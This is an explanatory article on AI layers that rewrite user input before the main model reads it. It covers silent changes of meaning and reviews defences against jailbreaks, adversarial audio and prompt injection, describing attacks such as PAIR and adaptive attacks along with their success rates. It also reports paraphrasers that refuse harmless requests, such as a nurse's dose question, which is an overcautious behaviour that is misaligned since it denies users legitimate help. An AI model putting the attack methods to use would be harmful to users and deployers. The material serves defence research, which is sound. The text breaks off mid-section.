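# AI systems that rewrite user input: changed meaning, accountability and verification

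## What a cleanup layer does and why it can invent content

In many AI products, a user's input passes through another model before it reaches the one that answers. That first model may transcribe speech, reword a typed prompt, read a scanned page, translate a question or summarise a long session. A *cleanup layer* is any generative model that rewrites or converts input in this way before the *main model* receives it, whether for safety, clarity, length or format. The main model is the one that answers the user or acts on the request, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts the system into use and chooses its components. Deployers have sensible reasons for adding cleanup layers, but each layer writes a new message, which may differ in meaning from the original. Some people who build and study these systems would clean every input first, some would leave the user's words alone, and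 some would allow a rewrite only where the user can see it.

A patient might phone a pharmacy's voice assistant from a noisy street and say, "My doctor moved me to fifty milligrams." A speech enhancer removes the traffic noise, and a speech recogniser transcribes the cleaned audio. A safety rewrite then removes the patient's name and rephrases the rest before the main model reads the request. Such processing is ordinary. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes a chained pipeline (speech to text, then the agent, then text to speech) for those who want to "inspect or transform" the text between stages, for instance by running policy checks before the agent responds. The guide also describes a single model that takes in audio directly, so the transcript stage is optional. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, which documents a toolkit for adding safety checks to language models,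 describes "input rails" that can reject a user's input or alter it, for example by masking sensitive data or rephrasing.

Similar layers process other kinds of material. *Resynthesis* generates a new speech signal from features of the old one. A *paraphrase defence* uses a second model to reword a prompt so that an attack string hidden in it loses its effect. *Vision-language models*, which take images as well as text, now read many of the documents that people upload. *Compaction* replaces an agent's long history with a summary so that the agent can keep working within the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. If the summary omits a user's *side constraints* (standing instructions on how to do the task, such as "do not delete anything until I confirm"), the agent loses them.

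### Filters and generative layers

A filter only removes or rescales what is there. A simple speech filter works as a mask. It splits the sound into narrow frequency bands and multiplies each by a number, near one where speech dominates and near zero where noise does. A text filter might blank out card numbers. Filters can do harm, since deleting the word "not" reverses an instruction, but they can't replace one clear word with another. A mask that removes too much usually leaves a muffled patch, which a listener can notice and ask about.

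Generative layers can produce a wrong word that sounds clear. *AuraSE* (2026), which presents a speech enhancer of this type, describes the field's shift from masking and mapping to generative modelling and warns that generative models can produce fluent speech that changes the words or the speaker's identity. According to *PASE* (2025), such models learn the distribution of clean speech. Their output is a sample from that distribution, guided by the recording.

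The property at stake is *faithfulness*: how far the layer's output says what its input said, with nothing added, dropped or altered. Faithfulness is separate from truth (a faithful rewrite of a false statement is still false) and from fluency. Suppose a user types "Send the draft to Dana, but don't copy legal." A rewrite can depart from that in three basic ways:

- An insertion adds content: "Send the draft to Dana today, but don't copy legal."
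- An omission drops it: "Send the draft to Dana."
- A substitution exchanges it: "Send the draft to Diana, but don't copy legal."

Speech researchers' standard measure, *word error rate*, is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct text. It doesn't account for meaning, so dropping a stray "well" counts as one error, the same as changing "fifty" to "fifteen".

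A change of meaning is a *silent rewrite* when nobody tells the user or the main model about it. The patient on the phone sees no transcript, and the main model gets a sentence that any patient might say. Many silent rewrites are subtler than a wrong number. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models, most of them small, to paraphrase single sentences, then checked whether each paraphrase expressed the same degree of certainty as the original. The certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of scientific findings and in 24% to 38% of sentences from radiology reports. In one case, a radiologist had offered lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause. Most of the models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. The exact rates are uncertain, because another language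 model judged the paraphrases and even the human annotators who checked its judgments agreed only weakly with one another. The tendency to raise certainty is harder to dismiss, since random disagreement would push in both directions.

### When the evidence is weak

The standard explanation for invented content is older than today's language models. *Cluster Expansions and Iterative Scaling for Maximum Entropy Language Models*, a paper from 1995, sets out the "noisy channel" view of speech recognition and machine translation. A speaker picks a message *x*, a noisy channel turns it into an observed signal *y*, and a decoder looks for the message with the highest probability given the signal. Bayes' rule supplies that probability:

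$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate message accounts for the sound. The second, the prior, measures how common the message is, regardless of the sound. Engineers called this prior the "language model", a term that stayed in use after the method was replaced. A *language prior* is a model's learned expectation of what people usually say. The prior hardly matters when the recording is clear, because the likelihood is close to zero for every candidate but one. When the recording is poor, several candidates fit about equally well, and the prior determines which one is chosen.

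Fifteen and fifty are a well-known trap. NCC MERP's *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions*, from a US council on medication errors, advises people who dictate a dose of 50 mg to say "fifty milligrams" and then "five zero milligrams". Now suppose that, of callers who name one of these two doses, 90% mean fifteen and 10% mean fifty, and that the patient's recording favours "fifty" by three to one. The weights are:

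- fifteen: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- fifty: 0.1 × 3 = 0.3

The probability of "fifteen" is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The sound pointed to fifty, and the best guess is still fifteen.

The layer is working properly. If the 90% figure is right, a layer that writes "fifteen" will be correct on three out of four recordings like this one, and no other rule would do better. But all the errors affect patients with the unusual dose, because every caller who says "fifty" over a line this bad is transcribed as saying "fifteen". A layer that samples from the probabilities, as generative models often do, would write "fifty" a quarter of the time. It would transcribe some of these callers correctly but get some who said "fifteen" wrong. Either way, the main model receives a definite number in plain text, with no sign that the odds were 75 to 25.

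The recording would have to favour "fifty" by more than nine to one before the best guess changed. That is what "five zero" is good for. If those two words favour fifty by ten to one on their own, the combined evidence is thirty to one and the probability of "fifty" rises to 77%. (A later layer with instructions to remove repetitions would delete them as clutter.)

A large language model has no separate prior, but it can behave as if it had one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied Bayes' rule to such models, claiming only that the problem a model has to solve takes that form, not that the model computes a likelihood and a prior. They then tested tasks where the prior should be irrelevant because each input has exactly one right answer. On a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable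 sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. Given the cipher text for "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", it changed "Annathon" to "Annabeth" and "Copyright" to "Prophetic". Those scores come from a model more than three years old, but the pattern of error still matters, and speech systems built on language models show something like it. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), drawing on earlier work, links invented words to language models that rely too heavily on linguistic priors and on the text they have already generated, and classes such words as a special case of insertion.

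Models also make copying errors that the prior does not explain. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings containing only two distinct symbols and to reformat lists of numbers, all well within the models' input limits. Every model failed on a substantial share of the tasks, and accuracy on longer strings often fell well below 50%. Wen and colleagues attribute the failures to how these models track position. To find the next symbol, the model apparently searches for an earlier spot with similar surroundings, and in a repetitive string many spots look alike. The researchers chose repetitive strings on purpose, so models should copy ordinary prose much more accurately. Still, a generative layer may not return a message intact, even when nothing in it needs changing.

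### Why looking clean costs accuracy

Deployers want the output of a cleanup layer to look clean, but research on image restoration shows that meeting this demand can make the output less accurate. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) considers methods that take a damaged image and output a restored one. It defines distortion as the average difference between the restored image and the original, and perceptual quality as how closely restored images, as a population, resemble real ones. Perceptual quality is highest when nobody could tell the two apart. The paper assumes that no method can fully undo the damage, because more than one original could have led to the same damaged image. It proves that this limits how accurate and realistic any method can be at once, and that a method at the limit can become more realistic only by becoming less accurate. The result holds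 for every measure of distortion and nearly every way of comparing the two populations.

When distortion is measured as squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest achievable error. A method can achieve perfect realism within that limit by drawing at random from the originals that could have produced the input, each in proportion to its probability, so the output always looks real but is always a guess at the original.

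Choosing the single most probable original does not avoid the problem. In one of Blau and Michaeli's examples, the original is −1, 0 or 1, and noise blurs it. If −1 and 1 are each more than about 1.65 times as common as 0, this method never outputs 0, even if zeros make up 23% of all originals. In another example, they added noise to a mix of handwritten digit images and blank ones. As the noise increased, the most probable answer was increasingly often a blank. The dataset held 5,400 blanks and about 54,000 digits, but each digit was drawn a little differently, so a blank was far more probable than any particular digit image before the noisy image was considered.

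In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) measure hallucination as the uncertainty of the restoration error, which is roughly how widely the possible errors spread once the damaged input is known. The damage leaves some uncertainty about the original that no method can remove. They proved that the minimum achievable uncertainty rises as restorations become more realistic, and that perfect realism requires at least twice the unavoidable amount. This is because a perfectly realistic restoration is a new random draw from the originals that fit the input. The true original is another such draw, and the difference between two independent draws varies more than either draw does.

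"At least twice" is compatible with Blau and Michaeli's "at most twice" because the two results measure different quantities and require different kinds of realism. Blau and Michaeli require only that the restored images look real as a whole, while Cohen and colleagues require realism given each particular input, which is stricter. Cohen and colleagues derive their general bound for one measure of realism and only conjecture that it extends to others. Their experiments cover enlarging images and filling in missing regions, and use an upper bound on uncertainty because the uncertainty itself is hard to estimate.

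The basic trade-off should hold for sentences too, because Blau and Michaeli's argument concerns probability distributions and doesn't depend on pixels. Cohen and colleagues define uncertainty for continuous quantities, so their factor of two is not a prediction about transcripts. For text, realism means fluency. An accurate transcript of the patient's call would read something like "my doctor moved me to fif-(unclear) milligrams", which does not look like ordinary writing. A layer trained to produce ordinary writing fills in a number instead. Summaries are constrained further because they must also be short. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) covers the compression version of the result, in which Blau and Michaeli added a realism requirement to Claude Shannon's account of how much distortion is unavoidable with a limited number of bits.

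A better model will not entirely prevent invented content, because part of the problem lies in the input. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) shows that a restoration method can transfer a false detail into its output only when that detail would have been almost invisible in the measurements. It gives a computable limit on the size of such details for methods whose outputs are realistic and consistent with the input. It also proves that small false details are inevitable for broad classes of methods. These details are hard to catch by comparing output with input, because the true and false versions would have left nearly the same trace. Overall quality is also a poor guide. The paper cites a study of accelerated brain scans in which image quality matched or beat the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences, while new artefacts appeared in 84.8%.

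### The Xerox scanners

Software can silently substitute content even without a neural network. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the German computer scientist David Kriesel reports that he scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre in July 2013 and found wrong room areas in the copy. It listed one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. The digits were crisp and properly laid out. In a cost table, a 65 had become an 85, which was noticed because the numbers in such tables normally run in ascending order. Text recognition was switched off, so these were plain images.

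To save space, the Xerox machine cut each page into small patches, grouped similar ones, stored one representative per group and pasted it wherever a member of the group had appeared. When a small 6 was grouped with an 8, the copy showed a perfect 8. The stored patches acted as a prior, because the machine replaced the shape on the paper with a slightly different one it had already stored. The image format, JBIG2, also allows a lossless method that corrects such mistakes by saving the differences between each patch and its representative. Xerox seems to have left that step out.

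Xerox support staff had not known this could happen. A vice president then told Kriesel that the company did know, and that the roughly 300-page manual mentioned character substitution in the compression mode labelled "normal". Xerox recommended the "higher" setting, but Kriesel reproduced the fault there too. On August 12, Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could alter numbers in every mode. Hundreds of thousands of machines needed a patch. The notice in the manual hardly helps people reading the copies, since they have no reason to consult it. *A New Source of Data Errors* (2014) added scanning and photocopying to the recognised sources of error in numerical data.

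Scanning a page twice and comparing the results would have revealed the errors of one scanner model, which produced different numbers each time, but not those of another, which made the same errors on every pass. Kriesel points out that if only the scan survives, nobody can prove which character was on the paper where the scanner reused an image patch.

### Several layers in a row

The pharmacy's pipeline has three stages before the main model, and a call in another language might require a translator as a fourth. If each of the four independently changes the meaning of 1% of messages, about 3.9% arrive changed (1 − 0.99⁴). The same arithmetic applies within a single layer, because a generative model produces its output one token (a word or part of one) at a time. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that if each token has a small chance ε of error, the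 chance of a flawless output of length *T* falls roughly as (1 − ε)ᵀ. At one error per ten thousand tokens, a 500-token message has about a 5% chance of containing at least one.

Assuming that stages make errors independently simplifies the calculation, but the assumption is often false. The share of messages that arrive changed after all four stages could be as low as 1%, if every stage changes the same messages, or as high as 4%, if no two stages change the same one. The assumption matters more over longer chains, and *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) provides data to check it. In that study, 19 models edited a document and then reversed the edit, ten times over, so a perfect model would end with the original. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% after the first round trip. If each later round trip had caused the same loss independently,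 its score after the tenth would have been about 72%, but it was 80.9%. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 predicts 56%, and the measured score was 71.5%. Damage accumulated more slowly than independence predicts, probably because some documents are much harder than others and the errors are concentrated in them. The edits were far more demanding than what most cleanup layers do, so the scores reveal little about how much damage a light rewrite would cause. Belem and colleagues found similar growth in plain paraphrasing, where a small Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

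Later layers cannot be relied on to repair errors made by earlier ones. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed briefs of twelve facts through six successive hand-offs, with instructions to pass everything on. A strong model kept at least 97% of the facts in every message format, and most of its losses occurred at the first rewriting. A very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept between 61% and 82%. Halfway along some of the small model's chains, Zeng replaced one person's name with a plausible wrong one. The wrong name survived to the last message in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. Nothing else in the brief gave the right name, so even a stronger model could not have restored it from the message. Zeng observes that cost pressure is moving small models into these hand-off roles.

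## The case for rewriting input before the model reads it

Supporters of rewriting every input argue mainly from security. Many attacks on AI systems work only in one exact form. An attacker can run a program that searches for a string of near-gibberish which, added to a forbidden request, makes a chatbot comply. This is one kind of *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Attackers can also add noise to a recording, too faint for a listener to notice, that makes a speech recogniser transcribe a sentence nobody spoke. The search fits the string or the noise so closely to one model that small changes tend to ruin it. Ordinary requests depend less on exact wording. "How much should a ten-year-old take?" and "What is the dose for a child of ten?" should get the same answer. Rewording every input would therefore disrupt these attacks while preserving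 the meaning of honest requests.

Cleaning the input also spares the deployer from retraining the main model, which many can't do because they rent it. Retraining has had mixed results. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, trained a small model to refuse harmful requests that people had written. Machine-made attack strings then succeeded 95% of the time, down from 96% before the training.

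Google DeepMind has since had better results, though not with every tool. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, studied *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an instruction in an email to send out the user's passport number. Google trained Gemini 2.5 partly on such attacks. The most effective kind then succeeded through email 53.6% of the time, down from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0. The training covered email tools but not calendar tools, and the same kind of attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time through calendar entries. A rewriting layer does not need examples of the attacks it has to handle, so in principle it could cover the cases that training missed.

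### The paraphrase defence

Jain and colleagues tested the paraphrase defence on three small open models. Their attacker could use up to about half a million runs of freely available models to search for a 20-token attack string, but did not know that prompts would be paraphrased. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased each prompt in at most 100 tokens, and the main model saw only the paraphrase. The paraphraser usually restated the harmful request in plain words and left out the attack string because it had no meaning to restate, so the main model received an ordinary harmful request.

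Paraphrasing the input cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no attack string. On Guanaco the rate fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% that succeeded without a string. On Alpaca it fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca had hardly learned to refuse anything and complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a string. The paraphraser removes the attack, but the main model still has to refuse the request. Sometimes the paraphraser also refused, returning an apology instead of a paraphrase, so an attacker would have had to get past two models.

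Paraphrasing also made the models' answers to harmless prompts worse. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, performance dropped by about 10% with Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues therefore thought it most realistic to paraphrase only the prompts that a detector had flagged. They had tried a simple detector that looks for improbable text. It caught every string from the search program on nearly all the models, but it also flagged about one harmless prompt in ten. Blocking those users would be unacceptable, but they at least get an answer if their prompts are paraphrased instead. The other nine in ten harmless prompts reach the model unchanged.

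These results come from models that are long out of date, and later tests rely more on attacks in readable prose. One widely used method, PAIR, has a language model draft a persuasive prompt, read the target's reply and revise the prompt. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, give an example in which the prompt cast the model as a criminal planning a heist. The paraphraser rewrote this in smoother English but kept the role-play, and GPT-3.5 Turbo complied.

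That paraphrase failed as a defence because it was faithful. Rewording protects against attacks that depend on the form of a prompt, but a good paraphrase preserves attacks that depend on its meaning. To remove those, a rewriting layer would have to change the prompt's meaning on purpose, and it might also change the meaning of a prompt from a novelist with an honest reason to write about a heist.

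### SemanticSmooth and backtranslation

Two later designs try to get more protection from rewriting with fewer drawbacks. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents SemanticSmooth, which makes several altered copies of each prompt. It can alter a prompt in seven ways: correcting the spelling, putting the verbs into the past tense, swapping in synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing, and converting to the Markdown layout format. A small trained network chooses among these according to the prompt. The main model answers each copy, and a judging model marks each answer as compliance or refusal. The system then gives the user one answer, picked at random from the majority group.

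In the main tests, attackers prepared their prompts against the undefended model. On Vicuna, the defense cut the attack success rate of strings found by search from 97.3% to 4.0%, and that of PAIR from 93.7% to 22.0%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates fell from 53.3% to 4.0% and from 76.0% to 6.7%, respectively. Performance on harmless input dropped modestly, with Vicuna's AlpacaEval score falling from 86.9 to 84.4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 94.8 to 87.3. The paper came out in December 2025, but both models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

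The vote counts only whether each copy drew an answer or a refusal. It doesn't compare what the answers say, and these scores don't reveal that gap. If one copy of a patient's question changes "fifty" to "fifteen" and the main model answers it like the others, that copy counts with the majority, and the patient may receive its answer. Some of the alterations also change meaning by design. Putting "the pump fails at 40 degrees" into the past tense, for example, turns a recurring fault into a single past failure.

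Backtranslation avoids most of this because the main model receives the user's prompt as written. In Wang and colleagues' method, the main model answers first. A second model is given only the answer and guesses what request could have produced it, picking the most harmful guess if several fit. The guessed request goes back to the main model. If the main model refuses it, the system refuses the original prompt too. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer unchanged. Because an attacker controls the prompt and not the answer, the guess tends to be a plain statement of what the attacker wanted. For the heist prompt above, the guess was a bare request to steal, which the main model refused.

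With Vicuna as the main model, backtranslation cut the success rate of attack strings found by search from 92% to 2% and that of PAIR from 92% to 6%. A bad guess can lead to the refusal of a harmless prompt, so a filter discards guesses that fit the answer poorly. On a set of harmless prompts, ratings of Vicuna's answers fell from 6.80 to 6.34 out of ten with the filter and to 6.11 without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings fell only from 8.71 to 8.60. Backtranslation also increased the average time for a harmless prompt on the test machine from 42 seconds to 87, or to 50 if the second answer was stopped after 20 tokens. Paraphrasing took 45 seconds.

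These figures are from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models tested. The design is still relevant to this debate because it uses the rewrite only to test the prompt, and the user never receives the main model's answer to the rewrite.

### Cleaning audio

The same reasoning has a longer history in speech. MP3 compression discards parts of a sound that people barely hear, and an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to hide the noise in those parts. In *ADAGIO*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) made 500 recordings, each altered to make the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe a particular false sentence. They then compressed the recordings with MP3 or with AMR, a format built for speech. The attacks were not designed to survive the compression, and Das and colleagues said that an adaptive version was too slow and often failed to find a solution.

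| Defence | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, attacked speech | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.369 | 1.287 | 92.45% |
| AMR | 0.488 | 0.666 | 0% |
| MP3 | 0.400 | 0.780 | 0% |

A word error rate can exceed 1 because the recogniser may insert more words than the speaker said. MP3 stopped every attack and added about three errors per hundred words of clean speech, while AMR added about twelve. But an attack counted as successful only if the recogniser produced the attacker's sentence exactly. The middle column shows that transcripts of attacked recordings still contained 78 errors for every hundred words the speaker had said after MP3 compression, so removing the attacker's sentence did not recover most of the speaker's.

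A vocoder alters a recording more than compression does. It reduces the recording to a rough description of which frequencies are strong at each moment, then resynthesises a new waveform from that description. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested this defence against an attacker who had a full copy of the recogniser but no knowledge of the vocoder. Without a defence, the newer of the paper's two recognisers transcribed the attacker's sentence with a word error rate of 4.0%. With the vocoder, the rate was 100.1%, so the attack failed completely. The word error rate for what the speaker had actually said fell from 102.6% to 37.4%, though on clean speech it rose from 4.4% to 5.3%. Combining the vocoder with a recogniser retrained on noisy speech gave the best recovery, lowering the error rate on the speaker's words under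 attack to 15.8%, but retraining gives up the advantage of leaving the model unchanged.

Neural codecs are the current version of the idea. They encode speech as entries from a series of learned tables, each adding finer detail, and rebuild the sound from those entries. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested three of them against attacks meant to garble a transcript, not to plant a sentence in it. The codecs did well against noise prepared without regard to the codec. That noise raised the word error rate of a small Whisper model from 5.3% to 38.5%. MP3 and the internet-call format Opus brought it back to between 19% and 20%, and the neural codecs to between 9% and 11%.

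Older compression made the errors worse for the second recogniser, wav2vec 2.0. The attack had raised its word error rate only to 10.1%, and MP3 raised it further, to 17.5%, so the recogniser transcribed the cleaned audio less accurately than the attacked audio. The MP3 setting was harsh, the lowest bitrate the format allows, but a deployer who compresses all speech sacrifices some accuracy for every user, whether or not anybody is attacking them.

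### What paraphrasers do to harmless prompts

A paraphraser sometimes answers a prompt instead of rewording it. Jain and colleagues occasionally saw GPT-3.5 Turbo do this. Vicuna then received the answer as if the user had written it, and thanked the user for the information. A stronger paraphraser can fail more consistently. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a paper about disguising hateful or spam messages from classifiers, tested GPT-4o as a paraphrase defence. Given a standard instruction, GPT-4o consistently replied, "You have been trained on information available until October 2023." The researchers fixed this by rewriting the instruction. Someone reading the logs would notice a failure like that within minutes, but a paraphrase with one wrong detail looks normal.

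Refusals by the paraphraser are harder to weigh. Jain and colleagues note that a paraphraser adds protection when it refuses to rewrite a harmful request. But Shi and colleagues point out that a paraphraser with stricter rules than the main model will block requests the main model would properly have answered. A nurse asking about lethal doses, for example, could be refused by a paraphraser they didn't know was there.

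The best measurements of lost detail come from Ji and colleagues, who tested plain paraphrasing as a comparison for SemanticSmooth. One of their benchmarks checks whether answers meet explicit requirements, such as a length or a format. When a paraphraser rewrote the input first, Vicuna's score fell from 46.8% to 29.8% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 64.3% to 52.7%, most likely because some of the requirements never reached the main model. On PiQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, Vicuna fell from 68.4% to 34.8%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the paraphraser probably garbled the answer options rather than just making the questions harder. Formatting can do similar damage without changing much wording. Converting the input to markdown, with no other change, lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's PiQA score from 81.2% to 41.8%.

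When used alone, the alterations that gave the most protection also tended to lower the AlpacaEval score most. Summarising, which agents also use for compaction, cut PAIR's success rate against Vicuna from 93.7% to 26.7%, but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 86.9 to 63.1. Spelling correction kept the score at 81.9, but PAIR still succeeded 56.7% of the time. SemanticSmooth, which is trained to choose among the alterations, did better than either one on both measures, so the trade-off can be reduced, at least for attacks prepared without knowledge of the defence.

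Other tests found almost no loss of quality. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, paraphrasing lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating only from 8.71 to 8.43. Shi and colleagues had Gemini summarise 1,000 harmless emails under ten different prompts each, and the automatic quality score was slightly higher with paraphrasing than without. The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. Rewording the input does little harm to a summary of a spam email or the answer to a chatty question, but it may harm the response to a prompt with a word limit, two labelled options or a list of exceptions. Shi and colleagues say they would expect losses on complicated or detailed prompts, and that their data might not include any such prompts.

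Newer models paraphrase better, but not reliably. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), people checked GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3.1's paraphrases of questions for auditing language models. They judged between 33.4% and 92.1% of the paraphrases valid, depending on the model and the kind of rewording. Some rejected paraphrases kept the meaning but sounded unnatural. Changes of meaning made up between 0% and 53% of the errors.

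Researchers who depend on faithful paraphrases check them. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to reword mathematics problems, with instructions to keep every number, formula, unit and condition. A program then compared the numbers in the two versions and sent the problem back for rewording if any differed. A deployer could easily add the same check. It would catch a dose that changed from fifty to fifteen, but it would miss two swapped doses, a lost "not", or the shifts from "may cause" to "causes" that Belem and colleagues measured.

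Evidence on code is lacking. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a newer prompt-level defence, tested harmless use only on short factual questions. It warns against extending the result to coding, structured prompts, long texts or multi-turn conversations. One altered character can matter most in those inputs, and a layer that only deleted suspicious text would at least leave the rest unchanged.

### Attackers who know the layer is there

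Most of the results so far assume that the attacker prepares the attack before the defence appears, which favours the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. The codec study by Prescott and colleagues shows how much this difference can matter. Against noise prepared for the recogniser alone, a medium level of detail in the codec often worked best, because coarse settings damaged the speech and fine ones let the noise through. A deployer would naturally pick a medium setting.

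Prescott and colleagues then ran a standard adaptive attack, and the neural codecs looked even better. At one noise strength, Whisper's word error rate was about 7% with the neural codecs and 59% with MP3. But the attack's search had made little progress because its method ignored how a codec chooses entries from its tables. A third attack accounted for this and caused considerably more errors at the coarse and medium settings. The medium settings largely lost their advantage, and adding detail often helped or made no difference. The setting that appeared best had therefore depended on the attack used to test it. The experiments covered only small recognisers and attacks that garble speech.

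*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) found that compression, including MP3, is not a reliable defence against attacks that plant a chosen sentence, so the zeros from 2018 no longer hold for these attacks. Vocoders have held up somewhat better. Żelasko and colleagues let the attacker tune the noise against the vocoder and the older recogniser together. The resulting transcripts had a word error rate of 93.0% against the attacker's sentence and 97.6% against the speaker's own words, so the attacker could not plant the sentence but could stop the system from recognising what the speaker said.

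Work on images shows why stronger cleaning isn't a simple remedy. The leading method adds random noise to an attacked picture to hide the attacker's changes, then has an image generator remove the noise. With enough noise, attacked and clean pictures become impossible to tell apart, but the cleaned picture isn't guaranteed to show the same object as the original. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) call this failure a "purification error" in *NADD*. Their own method uses more noise than earlier ones and corrects the result back towards the original. It set a record on the ImageNet collection of photographs, but the classifier behind it still labelled only 44.23% of attacked pictures correctly when the attacker had full knowledge of the system.

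Text once looked safer, since searching over words is much slower than adjusting a sound or a picture. With full access to the paraphraser, Jain and colleagues could make an input that it "paraphrased" into a working attack string. They expected this to be harder for outsiders. Wang and colleagues then showed that an outsider needs only the system's replies. They ran PAIR twice, once against the bare model and once against the model with its paraphraser, on 50 harmful requests. Their figures, converted here to attack success rates, are as follows:

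| Main model | No defence | Paraphraser, attack prepared without it | Paraphraser, attack prepared against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64% | 22% | 36% |
| Llama 2 13B | 36% | 10% | 46% |
| Vicuna 13B | 92% | 20% | 96% |

Paraphrasing clearly no longer helped Vicuna. The attack success rate was 96% with paraphrasing and 92% without it, but that is a difference of two requests, too few to conclude that paraphrasing made the model easier to attack. Backtranslation also became less effective, but it kept the attack success rate to 44%.

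More recent work has found the same pattern in other defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each of a range of prompt-injection defences. On a small Qwen model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Yet *AlcaTRAz* observes that researchers still usually test defences of this kind against fixed attacks, and its own evaluation does the same. Published results therefore probably overstate how well rewriting layers work.

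Google's tests are the most relevant to products, and they cover the use of rewriting that is easiest to justify. Shi and colleagues paraphrased only the emails and calendar entries that Gemini retrieved, leaving the user's instructions unchanged. If paraphrasing garbled a stranger's email, the user could still open the original. On Gemini 1.5, paraphrasing cut the success rate of two kinds of attack from above 84% to 1% or less, and of a third from above 82% to between 36% and 40%. It was less effective on Gemini 2.0. Through calendar entries, all three kinds succeeded at least 96.8% of the time with no defence, and 53.0%, 17.6% and 77.4% of the time with paraphrasing.

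When the attackers could adapt, the first two figures fell to 31.2% and 4.8%, and the third rose to 95.2%. The falls are not reassuring, because a real attacker would use whichever method worked, and Shi and colleagues suspect that a defence can confuse an attacker's search program without making the model safer. Paraphrasing also delays every reply, because the main model can't start until the paraphraser has finished.

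The most successful defence in these tests did not change the text. A separate model, which did not see the calendar entry, judged whether the action Gemini was about to take made sense given the user's request. Adaptive attacks got past it at most 3.0% of the time, but it may miss an attack that resembles what the user asked for, such as forwarding the right emails to the wrong address.

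## The case for leaving the user's words alone

A layer that rewrites a message has only that message to work from. Its output can't contain more evidence about what the user meant than the original did, and it often contains less. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives a formula for the loss when a system transcribes speech. Let *A* be the audio, *T* its transcript and *Y* the correct response:

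$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

Each term on the right is the *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the audio (or the transcript) reduces uncertainty about the response. The difference is close to zero for a factual question, where the words are enough, and larger when the response depends on how the user spoke, as with sarcasm.

It can also be large when the line is bad. The pharmacy caller's recording favoured "fifty" over "fifteen" by three to one, but the layer wrote "fifteen" because that was the more common dose. Suppose the main model can open the patient's record, which makes the two doses equally likely. If it also had the audio, it would give "fifty" a probability of 75%. But the transcript contains only "fifteen", so the main model has no evidence that the audio favoured "fifty".

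Opponents of rewriting still need another way to defend against the attacks. They can block dangerous input, delete the dangerous part, change the main model, or stop untrusted text from controlling what the system does.

### Guard models

A guard model reads the input and scores how likely it is to be an attack or a forbidden request. If the score passes a threshold the deployer chose, the user gets a fixed refusal and the main model never runs. Otherwise the main model receives the input unchanged.

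Guards also refuse harmless requests. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, using ten open models that take speech directly. They turned 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests into synthetic speech, then separately tested a guard called VoiceShield and a defensive system prompt (a standing instruction to the main model). The last two columns show attack success rates for a jailbreak prompt read aloud and for an attacker who tries up to 20 versions of a request in different accents, emotions and other vocal styles.

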